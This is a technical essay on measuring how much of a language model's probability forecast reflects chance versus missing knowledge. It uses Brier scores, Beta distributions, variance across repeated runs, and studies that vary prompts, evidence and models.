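# Measuring how uncertain a language model is about its own probability forecasts

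## What is uncertain in a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A forecast of 60% can come from two different positions. The forecaster may understand the event well and have concluded that it is close to a coin toss, or may know so little that an hour of reading could move the figure to 30% or 90%. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. The problem is to find out how much of each lies behind a language model's forecast, since the number alone does not show it.

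### Questions, forecasts and scores

The simplest forecasting questions are binary, meaning they resolve to yes or no. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems in which one question was whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15. Resolution criteria written in advance define what counts as a yes. Once the date has passed, the organisers record the outcome Y as 1 or 0.

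People usually get a forecast from a language model by asking for one. In the prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots, the model plays a professional forecaster at a job interview. The prompt includes the question, background, the resolution criteria, a long summary of recent news and today's date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The last line must read "Probability: ZZ%". That number is the forecast, and any hesitation in the reasoning before it doesn't affect the score.

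The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because the expected score for an event with probability p is lowest when the forecast is exactly p. That lowest expected score is p(1−p), or 0.24 when p = 0.6. On events close to coin tosses, a forecaster who gives the exact probabilities therefore scores, on average, barely better than someone who always answers 50%.

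A forecaster is calibrated if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups forecasts of similar value and averages the gap between forecast and frequency across the groups. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured this error for several models of 2024 and 2025 on questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 was off by about 10 percentage points on average and the small open model Qwen3-8B by about 16, and both erred toward overconfidence. The researchers also tried asking for only a Yes or No and deriving the forecast by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. The results were worse. The models reasoned before they answered, and by the end of the reasoning nearly all the probability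 was on one word.

Neither calibration nor the Brier score shows whether a forecast is uncertain because the event is random or because the model lacks information. Suppose a model gives 60% to every event in two batches of a hundred. In the first batch, each event has a 60% chance. In the second, half the events have a 30% chance and half have a 90% chance, but the model cannot tell which is which. About sixty events happen in each batch, so the model looks well calibrated on both, with an average Brier score of about 0.24. On the second batch, a better-informed forecaster could have given 30% and 90% to the right events and scored about 0.15.

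The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Similarly, in a live contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points.

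### Chance, ignorance and what counts as given

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can answer only the question about the word. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that estimate for lack of data.

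For a one-off event, these ideas need definitions that don't depend on repeated tosses. The *event probability*, p*, is the probability of the event given some stated body of information. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew p* exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p* itself, which more knowledge or better reasoning could reduce. We can't observe p* for a single event. We observe only whether the event happens, and if it does, p* could have been anything above zero.

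How much of a forecast's uncertainty is epistemic depends on the stated body of information. Suppose the question is whether a company will file for a listing by March, and its board has already voted in private. Given everything in the press, the right probability might be 60%, and the uncertainty that remains counts as chance because reading more carefully would not reduce it. A director who was in the room has no uncertainty. Suppose also that a language model has seen three news articles and gives estimates between 45% and 70%. If the stated information is the whole press, that spread is epistemic, and more searching would narrow it. If the stated information is the board's minutes, p* is either 0 or 1 and all of the model's uncertainty is epistemic, including the part that counted as chance relative to the press.

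Adding a feature to a dataset can likewise remove aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of points overlap along one measured feature, so even the best classifier can offer only a probability in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty tends to rise because a model with more features needs more data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies the point to the coin, whose landing becomes more predictable to anyone who knows its full physical state. Some randomness may remain however much is known. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes randomness that is irreducible only within a chosen model from randomness that physical law makes irreducible, such as radioactive decay, though few questions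 on a forecasting platform depend on radioactive decay.

"Reducible" is also ambiguous, because whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the kind of data collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there is uncertainty that is not aleatoric and does not shrink with any amount of the usual data, but disappears after a single observation of a different kind. In the private vote example, a thousand resolved questions about other companies' listings would not reveal how this board voted, but one leaked memo would.

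Some researchers conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are no longer useful. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction is too coarse for the many ideas people use it to express, and proposes deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its loss function. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms, provided that whoever uses them names the resource, such as more data or extra features, that could reduce the uncertainty. That condition is fairly easy to meet in forecasting, but the answer depends on what information is taken as given. Dai and colleagues define p* relative to the text of the question alone. On that definition, a news search adds to the given information and so changes p* itself, rather than bringing the model closer to it. If p* is instead defined relative to everything public on the day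 of the forecast, the search leaves p* unchanged and reduces epistemic uncertainty about it. The second definition fits what people ordinarily mean when they say a model "hasn't read enough".

### A distribution over the probability

A single probability doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. The standard way to show this is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over the unknown event probability p. The mean m of this distribution is the forecast, and the variance v measures the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

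For binary events the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean and variance are

m = α / (α + β)

v = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every value of p is equally likely. Someone who starts with this distribution and watches draws with replacement from an urn of red and blue balls adds 1 to α for every red ball and 1 to β for every blue one, so α + β acts as a count of evidence. For a given mean m, the variance is m(1−m) / (α + β + 1), which falls as the count grows.

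The link between this distribution and the outcome takes only a few lines of algebra. Given p, the outcome Y has mean p and variance p(1−p). Without knowledge of p, its mean is m. Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, so the variance of Y is

Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])² = m − m² = m(1−m)

Now average the variance that would be left if p were known, using E[p²] = v + m²:

E[p(1−p)] = m − (v + m²) = m(1−m) − v

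Put the two lines together and the result is the law of total variance for a binary event:

Var(Y) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. E[p(1−p)] is the aleatoric part, and Var(p), which is v, is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman et al., 2024) shows what each term means when forecasts are scored by squared error, as in the Brier score. The total is the expected penalty for the best available forecast, m. The aleatoric part is the expected penalty for a forecaster who knows p. Var(p) is the difference between the two, which is how much learning p would lower the expected penalty.

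Total variance depends only on m, so every forecast of 60% has a total variance of 0.24. How much of that variance is epistemic depends on v, which a prompt ending in "Probability: ZZ%" does not elicit. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), which both have a mean of 0.6. The epistemic variance is 6 / (25 × 6) = 0.04 for Beta(3, 2) and 600 / (2,500 × 51), or about 0.0047, for Beta(30, 20). The table compares them with some simpler cases, including the mixed batch of 30% and 90% events and the private vote.

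| Belief about p | Forecast | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Beta(30, 20) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.2353 | 0.0047 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| p is 0.3 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| p is 1 (with probability 0.6) or 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Under Beta(3, 2), the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 25% to 90%, which rules out few values of p. Under Beta(30, 20), it runs from about 48% to 71%. Even for Beta(3, 2), the epistemic part is only a sixth of the total variance. Most of the expected Brier score can therefore come from chance even when a forecaster is very unsure of a probability, which makes epistemic uncertainty hard to detect in scores.

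### Variance or entropy

Most work on classifiers measures uncertainty with entropy rather than variance. For a binary event, entropy is −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). It splits additively, as variance does. The total is the entropy of the mean forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy given p, and the epistemic part is the remainder, called mutual information. Variance fits better here because it corresponds to squared error, so v is in the same units as the Brier score. Entropy corresponds to the logarithmic score, and anyone who scores forecasts that way has good reason to prefer it.

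Entropy also makes the measured width of a belief depend on its location. Suppose one forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. The variance of p is 0.01 for both, but mutual information is about 0.03 bits for the first and 0.11 bits for the second. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) object that moving a belief toward 0 or 1 doesn't change how much the forecaster knows, so the measure should stay the same or fall. In their experiments, though, variance and mutual information did about equally well when used as measures of epistemic uncertainty to spot images unlike a network's training data.

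Hüllermeier and Waegeman reject the entropy of the second-order distribution as a measure of its spread because entropy ignores where the probability mass lies. A distribution spread evenly over the middle half of the interval from 0 to 1 has the same entropy as one spread evenly over the two outer quarters, but the second has seven times the variance and describes a very different state of belief.

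They also have a reservation about variance. It isn't highest for the flat distribution, Beta(1, 1), which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing about p. The flat distribution has a variance of 1/12, about 0.083, while a forecaster who is sure that p is either 0 or 1, but has no idea which, has a variance of 0.25. That forecaster's variance is three times as high, even though they know more about p, having ruled out everything in between. Mutual information has the same flaw, and Sale and colleagues note that requiring a maximum at the flat distribution is itself controversial. The reservation is fair if v is supposed to measure how little someone knows. But v ranks the two forecasters correctly as a measure of how much the expected Brier score would fall if someone revealed p, because the person who suspects a private vote would gain the most from learning its result.

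### Does a single event have a probability to be unsure of?

The online essay *Ranges of Probabilities* presents an old objection to the idea of being uncertain about a probability, in a dialogue about a presidential election. Alice puts a candidate's chance of winning at 36.5%. Bob puts it at 30% to 43% and thinks Alice claims too much precision. Alice answers that there is no true probability for Bob to be unsure of. The candidate will either win or lose, someone who knew everything would say 0 or 1, and a probability already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty. On this view, being uncertain about your own uncertainty means being unsure what you believe. And if Bob had to name fair odds for a bet, he would name a single number too.

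*It's all in your head* (2026), which treats every probability as a degree of belief, cites a well-known theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If a person's beliefs about a long run of draws do not depend on the order of the draws, those beliefs are mathematically equivalent to an unknown chance with a distribution over it. So a distribution over the make-up of an urn makes sense even to someone who thinks probability is only a degree of belief. The theorem does not apply to a presidential election, because an election is not one of a long run of interchangeable draws.

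*Ranges of Probabilities* defends Bob's range differently, as a description of how far his forecast may move as new evidence comes in. The essay imagines an urn with a hidden dial. A red ball comes out if the dial is above the midpoint and a blue one if it is below, so the draw involves no chance. Two observers can still collect clues about the dial. One has seen six clues that point to red and four that point to blue, and the other has seen sixty and forty. Both put red at about 60%, but the next clue moves the forecast of the observer with ten clues much further. The same happens with the Beta distributions in the ordinary urn, where one more red ball raises the forecast from 60% to 66.7% under Beta(3, 2) and to 60.8% under Beta(30, 20).

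This reply still holds when written in algebra. Let q be the forecast that a consistent reasoner will hold after seeing some specified evidence. Today's forecast is the average of q over everything the evidence might turn out to be, and the law of total variance holds with q in place of p. Var(q) is the expected improvement in the Brier score from seeing that evidence, and its definition doesn't involve a true probability. But Bob does have to say which evidence he means. A month of polls might move his forecast by a few points. The election result will move it to 0 or 1, so if he counts that as evidence, all of his variance is epistemic, as it was for the reader who wanted the board's minutes.

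Alice is still right about the bet. If a forecaster must commit to one number now, only the mean matters, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept. The width of Bob's range matters when the forecaster can decline to answer, wait, or look something up. Bob's reading is also hard to apply to a language model, because his range describes a reasoner who changes a forecast only when new evidence arrives. Given the same question and the same news, a language model can answer 55% and then, a minute later, 70%.

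## Measuring how much repeated forecasts vary

The simplest way to look for epistemic uncertainty in a language model is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. This requires no training or access to the model's internals, so it works with any model that answers prompts.

### The procedure

Measuring this variation requires using one model and one prompt, and holding constant everything that could change the forecast for a good reason. This includes the wording of the question, the resolution criteria, the date in the prompt, the news articles, the model version and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The version matters because companies can change the model behind a name. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) requested forecasts about the fate of cancer trials from Gemini 3.5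 Flash, but Google's servers returned answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Then make K runs, each in a new conversation so that no run can see an earlier answer, and record the final probabilities p₁ to p_K. Their mean and sample variance are

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K

s² = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] / (K − 1)

The divisor is K − 1 because the runs lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of infinitely many runs, so dividing by K would underestimate the variance on average. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to ten runs per question of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Their forecaster searched the web afresh in every run, so their variance includes differences in the search results. If every run used the same evidence, the variance would reflect only the randomness in the model's own text.

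The sample variance s² describes how far a single run tends to fall from the model's long-run average answer. The mean of K runs has a variance of about s²/K, so after a hundred runs its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single run. s²/K measures how precisely the runs estimate the model's average answer. It does not measure the model's epistemic uncertainty about the event, because it shrinks toward zero as K grows, even though extra runs give the model no new information.

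### Same mean, different spread

In this invented example, a model forecasts five times whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and five times whether a mining company will sell one of its subsidiaries by June.

| | Rate cut | Subsidiary sale |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40, 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 0.02 | 0.38 |
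| Variance, dividing by K | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Sample variance s², dividing by K − 1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Variance of the mean, s²/K | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Total variance of the outcome | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Aleatoric part, if runs are draws of p | 0.236 | 0.164 |

The last row comes from treating the five answers as a second-order distribution, in which the event probability p is equally likely to be any of the five values. The law of total variance then applies, and the variance of p is calculated by dividing by K because these five values are the whole distribution. The aleatoric part is 0.24 − 0.004 = 0.236 for the rate cut and 0.24 − 0.076 = 0.164 for the subsidiary, where it also equals the average of p(1−p) over the five runs.

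On this reading, epistemic uncertainty makes up less than 2% of the total for the rate cut and almost a third for the subsidiary. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the rate-cut runs has α + β = 59, which would correspond to the evidence from 59 draws in the urn example. For the subsidiary, α + β is about 2.

### Where the spread comes from

That reading rests on an assumption, because the runs aren't draws from anything that represents the model's beliefs about p. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst who is unsure of a model's parameters describes them with a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to values that fit the data better. Drawing many sets of parameters from it and computing a forecast from each gives a true second-order distribution, which normally narrows as data accumulate. Repeated runs of a language model all use the same parameters, and they differ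 because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If an early pick leads one run to start from historical base rates and another from yesterday's headline, their forecasts can end up 30 points apart.

The spread therefore depends on how the model turns information into text, and may not reflect how much information it has. A model with no information about the mining company might answer 50% every time, which gives a variance of zero. Another model might reason to the right answer in every run but then write 55%, 60% or 65% more or less arbitrarily.

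The algebra shows what repetition misses. Write each run as

p_k = p* + b + e_k

where b is the error that all runs share and e_k is the part that differs from run to run, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected squared distance between a single run and the event probability is b² + σ². The sample variance estimates σ², and no number of runs reveals b. In Fezzi's study, Claude Opus 5.5 put the chance that a trial would run to completion at 66% on average, while 75% of the trials did. When Fezzi repeated the prompt on a subset of the trials, the typical forecast moved by only about 2 points. Averaging more runs would have given a more precise estimate of a figure that was, on average, about 10 points too low.

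People who evaluate models on benchmarks do nearly the same calculation and attach the labels the other way round. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) considers N coding problems that a model attempts R times each, and writes the variance of the average score as

Var(score) = (1/N) (σ_b² + μ_w / R)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the success probability between problems, and μ_w is the average of p(1−p) within problems. The between-problem term is called "epistemic" because it comes from testing only a sample of all possible problems, and the run-to-run term is called "aleatoric". These labels make sense when each run ends in a pass or a fail and researchers want to know the success rate, since differences between runs are then due to chance. But a forecasting run ends in an opinion about an outside event, and random variation in the wording of the reasoning doesn't measure how random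 the event is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the more neutral names "data variance" and "prediction variance". For forecasts, "sampling variance" is similarly neutral, and it leaves open whether the quantity tends to be larger when forecasts are worse, which can be tested only on resolved questions.

### How many runs are enough

Estimating a variance takes far more data than estimating a mean. If the K runs are roughly normal with true variance σ², the standard error of the sample variance s² is σ²√(2/(K−1)). Dividing by σ² gives the relative standard error in the table below. If two questions have the same true variance, the larger sample variance divided by the smaller will still exceed the value in the last column in one pair out of twenty, by chance alone.

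| Runs per question | Relative standard error of s² | Ratio exceeded in 1 of 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 39 |
| 5 | 71% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 47% | 4.0 |
| 33 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 201 | 10% | 1.3 |

In the invented example, the subsidiary question's sample variance is 19 times the rate cut question's. Five runs are just about enough to show that the two questions differ in variability, but too few to estimate either variance precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate cut question's true variance is 0.0018 to 0.041, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 to 20 percentage points.

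Dai and colleagues compared sampling variance with forecasting error using three runs per question for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for each open model. With three runs, one question can easily look ten times as uncertain as another even if the model is equally variable on both. This noise changes how the questions rank by uncertainty, so sampling variance may look like a poorer guide to error than it would with more runs.

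The formula also assumes that runs cluster around a central value, but some models' runs do not. Suppose a model answers 0% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The true variance is 0.09 (a standard deviation of 30 percentage points), yet 59% of five-run samples would contain five identical answers and so have a sample variance of zero.

Averaging the variance over many questions makes the estimate much more precise. With five runs on each of 50 equally variable questions, the relative standard error of the average variance is only 10%, so a researcher can learn how much a model's forecasts vary in general while learning little about any one question. For one of their methods, Yuan and colleagues averaged the ten-run variances within groups of about seven related questions. Such averaging hides the differences between questions that someone looking for epistemic uncertainty wants to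 see.

### Probabilities or log-odds

The variance of repeated forecasts depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows in magnitude without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 3% are as far apart in probability as forecasts of 50% and 52%, but 14 times as far apart in log-odds. An insurer pricing a rare disaster would care much more about the difference between 1% and 3%, which triples the expected claims, than about the difference between 50% and 52%.

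The probability scale is the natural choice for work with the Brier score, since the split into aleatoric and epistemic variance holds only on that scale. Its drawback is that the variance can't exceed m(1−m), where m is the mean forecast. This limit is 0.0475 when the mean is 5% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Ranking questions by sampling variance therefore partly ranks them by how close their mean forecasts are to 50%.

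Log-odds remove the ceiling, but they are infinite at 0% and 100%. Before converting to log-odds for a recalibration step, Fezzi raised every forecast below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowered every forecast above 99.5% to 99.5%. With those limits, runs split evenly between 0% and 100% have a log-odds variance of 28. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the same runs have a variance of 48. For a model that often answers 0% or 100%, the measured variance therefore depends as much on the choice of limits as on the model.

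The choice of scale also affects the mean. The log-odds mean of the five subsidiary runs, converted back to a probability, is about 65% instead of 60%, because the two runs at 90% count for more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports better scores from averaging in log-odds, partly because the result stays further from 50% when the runs agree. It calls this preference "empirical, not formal", since the proof that averaging improves the expected Brier score covers only the ordinary mean. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability scale worked better for a related method, which used the sampling variance to decide how far to move each forecast toward the average for related questions. The method lowered the Brier score by 0.9% on the probability scale but raised it by 2.3% on the log-odds scale.

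*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* counts a failed run, such as one where the network times out, as a forecast of 50%. This does limited harm to a log-odds mean but would badly distort an estimate of variance. For example, four runs at 5% and one failure recorded as 50% have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, all of it due to the failure. Fezzi avoided this problem by repeating failed calls.

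### Temperature and rounding

At each step the model gives every possible token i a score z_i, and the software picks tokens with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is picked 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. A user can therefore raise or lower the sampling variance without changing the model, and no temperature is uniquely correct for measuring it. The practical choice is to measure the variance at the temperature the forecaster will run at, and to report that temperature with the result.

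Comparisons between models need particular care. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) repeated each prediction six times and found that standard deviations differed between model families, partly because each family ran with its own settings. The researchers ran the Llama models at a temperature of 0.01 to prevent badly formatted answers.

Some companies don't let users set the temperature. In Fezzi's study, Claude's interface did not accept a value, and GPT-5.5 ran at its defaults. Fezzi set Gemini's temperature to zero, but its forecasts still varied between runs about as much as the others' did. One known reason is that servers process many requests together, which introduces tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of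 the text may then differ too.

Rounding can distort the measured spread when the spread is small. Prompts commonly ask for a whole percentage, and models often answer in multiples of five. Suppose a model's reasoning supports a forecast near 57%. Rounding may hide small differences between runs if every run gives 55%, or enlarge them if some runs give 60%. If five of six runs give 60% and one gives 65%, the sample standard deviation is 2.0 percentage points, so a spread of that size may only reflect one run rounding to the next multiple of five.

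### How much forecasts vary in practice

Fezzi asked four models whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, giving them each trial's registry record with the title and identifier removed. For a random subset of 150 trials, each model answered the same prompt six times per trial. The median standard deviation across the six forecasts was between 1.8 and 2.2 points for all four models.

The median doesn't show how much DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's consistency differed between trials. On 43% of the trials it gave the same forecast all six times, while on 21% its six forecasts included both 0% and 100%, which means a standard deviation of at least 32 points. Because of these swings, the chance that DeepSeek gave a randomly chosen completed trial a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one also varied from run to run, between 72% and 80%. For Claude, the range was 93% to 94.5%.

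These figures may understate how much the models' forecasts would vary on unresolved events, because some of the agreement between runs may come from memory. Given a trial's design, Claude named its exact registry number 69% of the time, and the models recalled many of the outcomes.

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used far more items but fewer repeats. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They made three identical calls for each of 6,075 real survey responses. The standard deviation across the three calls averaged 2.2 points. Differences between calls for the same survey response accounted for about 4% of the total variance, and differences between survey responses accounted for the rest.

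The 96% figure depends partly on how different the items are. The scores in this study had a standard deviation of about 16 points because they covered booms and recessions over more than twenty years. If the standard deviation had been only 3 points, with the same noise, differences between items would have accounted for less than half of the variance. The prompt also encouraged agreement. When an executive had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included those answers and an instruction to treat them as a strong guide. The study shows how steady a model's numbers can be, but it provides no evidence about event probabilities, because an optimism score has no outcome to check it against.

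Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested AuditForecast, a system in which a model computes a base probability, often from a standard statistical formula, and then multiplies the odds by a factor for each further piece of evidence. They ran the whole process, including the search, five times on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the forecasts averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and it exceeded 10 points on only two or three questions.

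Cao and colleagues call these forecasts highly stable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system whose agents search the web independently, calls individual runs unstable enough to undermine benchmark results. The difference may be partly because AuditForecast leaves the final arithmetic to a fixed rule and most of its test questions came due within a week. When the same evidence appeared in several runs, GPT-5.4 gave it similar weight each time. The differences in weight would move a 50% forecast by only about 2 percentage points, so much of the remaining spread probably came from the base probability or from evidence that only some runs used.

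Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how much forecasts vary between runs as a baseline for testing how far planted news articles could move them. They ran a forecaster built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on each of 500 questions with different random seeds. The forecasts changed by 6 points on average, and 12% crossed from one side of 50% to the other.

Each forecast in that study was the median of five samples, which hides some of the variation between single samples. If the forecasts are normally distributed, an average change of 6 points between two of them implies that each has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If all of that variation came from the five samples, a single sample would have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

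| Study | What the model forecast | Repeats | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezzi | Completion of 150 cancer trials | 6 | Median standard deviation 1.8–2.2 points |
| Graham and colleagues | 6,075 optimism scores | 3 | Mean standard deviation 2.2 points |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 Polymarket questions | 5 | Mean standard deviation about 4 points |
| Lu and Zhang | 500 benchmark questions, medians of five samples | 2 | Mean change 6 points |

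Brier scores can also be used to estimate the variation. For any question, the expected score of one run exceeds that of a K-run mean by σ²(1 − 1/K), where σ² is the variance of the forecasts across runs. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, a single run scored 0.1517 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. The difference of 0.01 implies an average variance of about 0.011, or a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. That is well above the figures in the table, but an average variance gives more weight to large swings than a mean or median standard deviation does. If 95 questions in a hundred had a standard deviation of 4 points and the other five had one of 40, the average variance would be 0.0095, close to the estimate of 0.011. The mean or median standard deviation can therefore be low even when a few questions account for most of the variance.

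The typical figures are implausibly small if taken literally as epistemic uncertainty. A standard deviation of 2 points is a variance of 0.0004, which for a forecast of 60% would mean that more than 99% of the uncertainty was due to chance. But all the cancer trials had ended before Fezzi questioned the models, and the results were in a public registry, so none of the uncertainty was due to chance relative to that registry. The prompt left out the line giving the trial's status in all six runs, so the spread between runs doesn't measure the uncertainty caused by leaving it out.

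## Varying the prompt, the evidence and the model

Variance reflects only what changed between runs, so repeating one prompt cannot reveal information missing from the prompt, such as the status of Fezzi's cancer trials. To detect such gaps, researchers have to vary something other than the random choice of words, and they have four main options.

| What changes | Ignorance it can reveal | Main cost |
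|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The forecast depends on how the question is put | Writing versions that describe exactly the same event |
| Searches and evidence | The forecast depends on facts that some searches miss | A new search, or a different set of documents, for each run |
| Model | Different training data and methods lead to different views | Access to several models of similar skill |
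| Parameters | The training data leave the right parameters uncertain | Training several copies, or access to the model's weights |

### Wording

If a model is given the same question in two wordings, any consistent difference between the answers comes from how the model handles the question, since the facts are the same. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill will pass at 40%, and in a separate run puts the chance that it will fail at 45%. The second answer implies a 55% chance of passing. Repeating the first prompt a hundred times might never reveal this conflict. Both wordings must describe the same event, however. Changing "by June 1" to "by the end of June" adds four weeks, so the forecast should change.

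According to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), people also benefit from varying how they approach a question. Averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but the gain is larger when the person reconsiders the question from a different premise.

Adding context to a prompt can change the size of the measured spread without much changing which questions look most uncertain. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders who read the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference and forecast interest rates. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of their forecasts. One prompt contained only the transcript, and another added figures on market volatility around the previous three conferences. The 90 conferences ranked similarly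 by disagreement under both prompts, with rank correlations above 0.7. But for ten-year rates, disagreement exceeded actual market volatility by an average of 0.062 percentage points under the first prompt and 0.007 under the second. A rule such as "treat a standard deviation above 10 points as ignorance" may therefore need a new threshold whenever the prompt changes.

### Searches and evidence

When a forecasting system searches the web anew in each run, the runs can find different facts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives an example from its system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). The question, which resolved No, was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. Five runs started at 50%, but their searches found different evidence,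 and the final forecasts had a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The lowest of the five final forecasts was 28%. In that run, the forecast dropped to 5% after the model read that attempts to rename places usually fail, then jumped to 65% when it found the president's order and a changed label on Google Maps. After several inconclusive searches, the model found signs that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and took this into account only in its final reasoning. The other four runs missed this detail, and their forecasts averaged about 64%. The spread therefore came partly from what each run found and partly from how the model interpreted it.

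The disagreement between runs was a useful warning here, because more research could have settled how the site makes its maps. But it was too small as a measure of ignorance, because most of the runs had missed the same fact about the fixed images. If someone who knew that fact would have said 10%, the mean forecast was 47 points too high, more than twice the standard deviation of the forecasts.

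Researchers can also control the evidence by dealing out different documents to different runs. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, analyse this with a simple model in which a fraction s of the evidence is common to all the agents and the rest is private. An agent's error is s times an error from the common documents plus (1 − s) times an error from its private ones. If these errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two agents' errors is

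s² / [s² + (1 − s)²]

The correlation between agents is 1 when they share all their documents, 0.5 when they share half and 0 when they share none. In practice, agents that run the same model would remain correlated even with no shared documents, because the model may misread different documents in the same way.

Li and colleagues divided the evidence for each forecast among agents and let them exchange arguments. Across 250 Polymarket questions, this method's Brier score was 13% lower than that of the best rival. They tuned a final correction on those same questions, but with the correction unchanged the method also beat the best rival by 18% on a second set. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents read the same documents. On one question, agents with identical documents all relied on the same misleading one and agreed on a forecast with a Brier score of 0.46. With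 divided evidence, one agent kept an independent reading and persuaded the others, for a score of 0.07.

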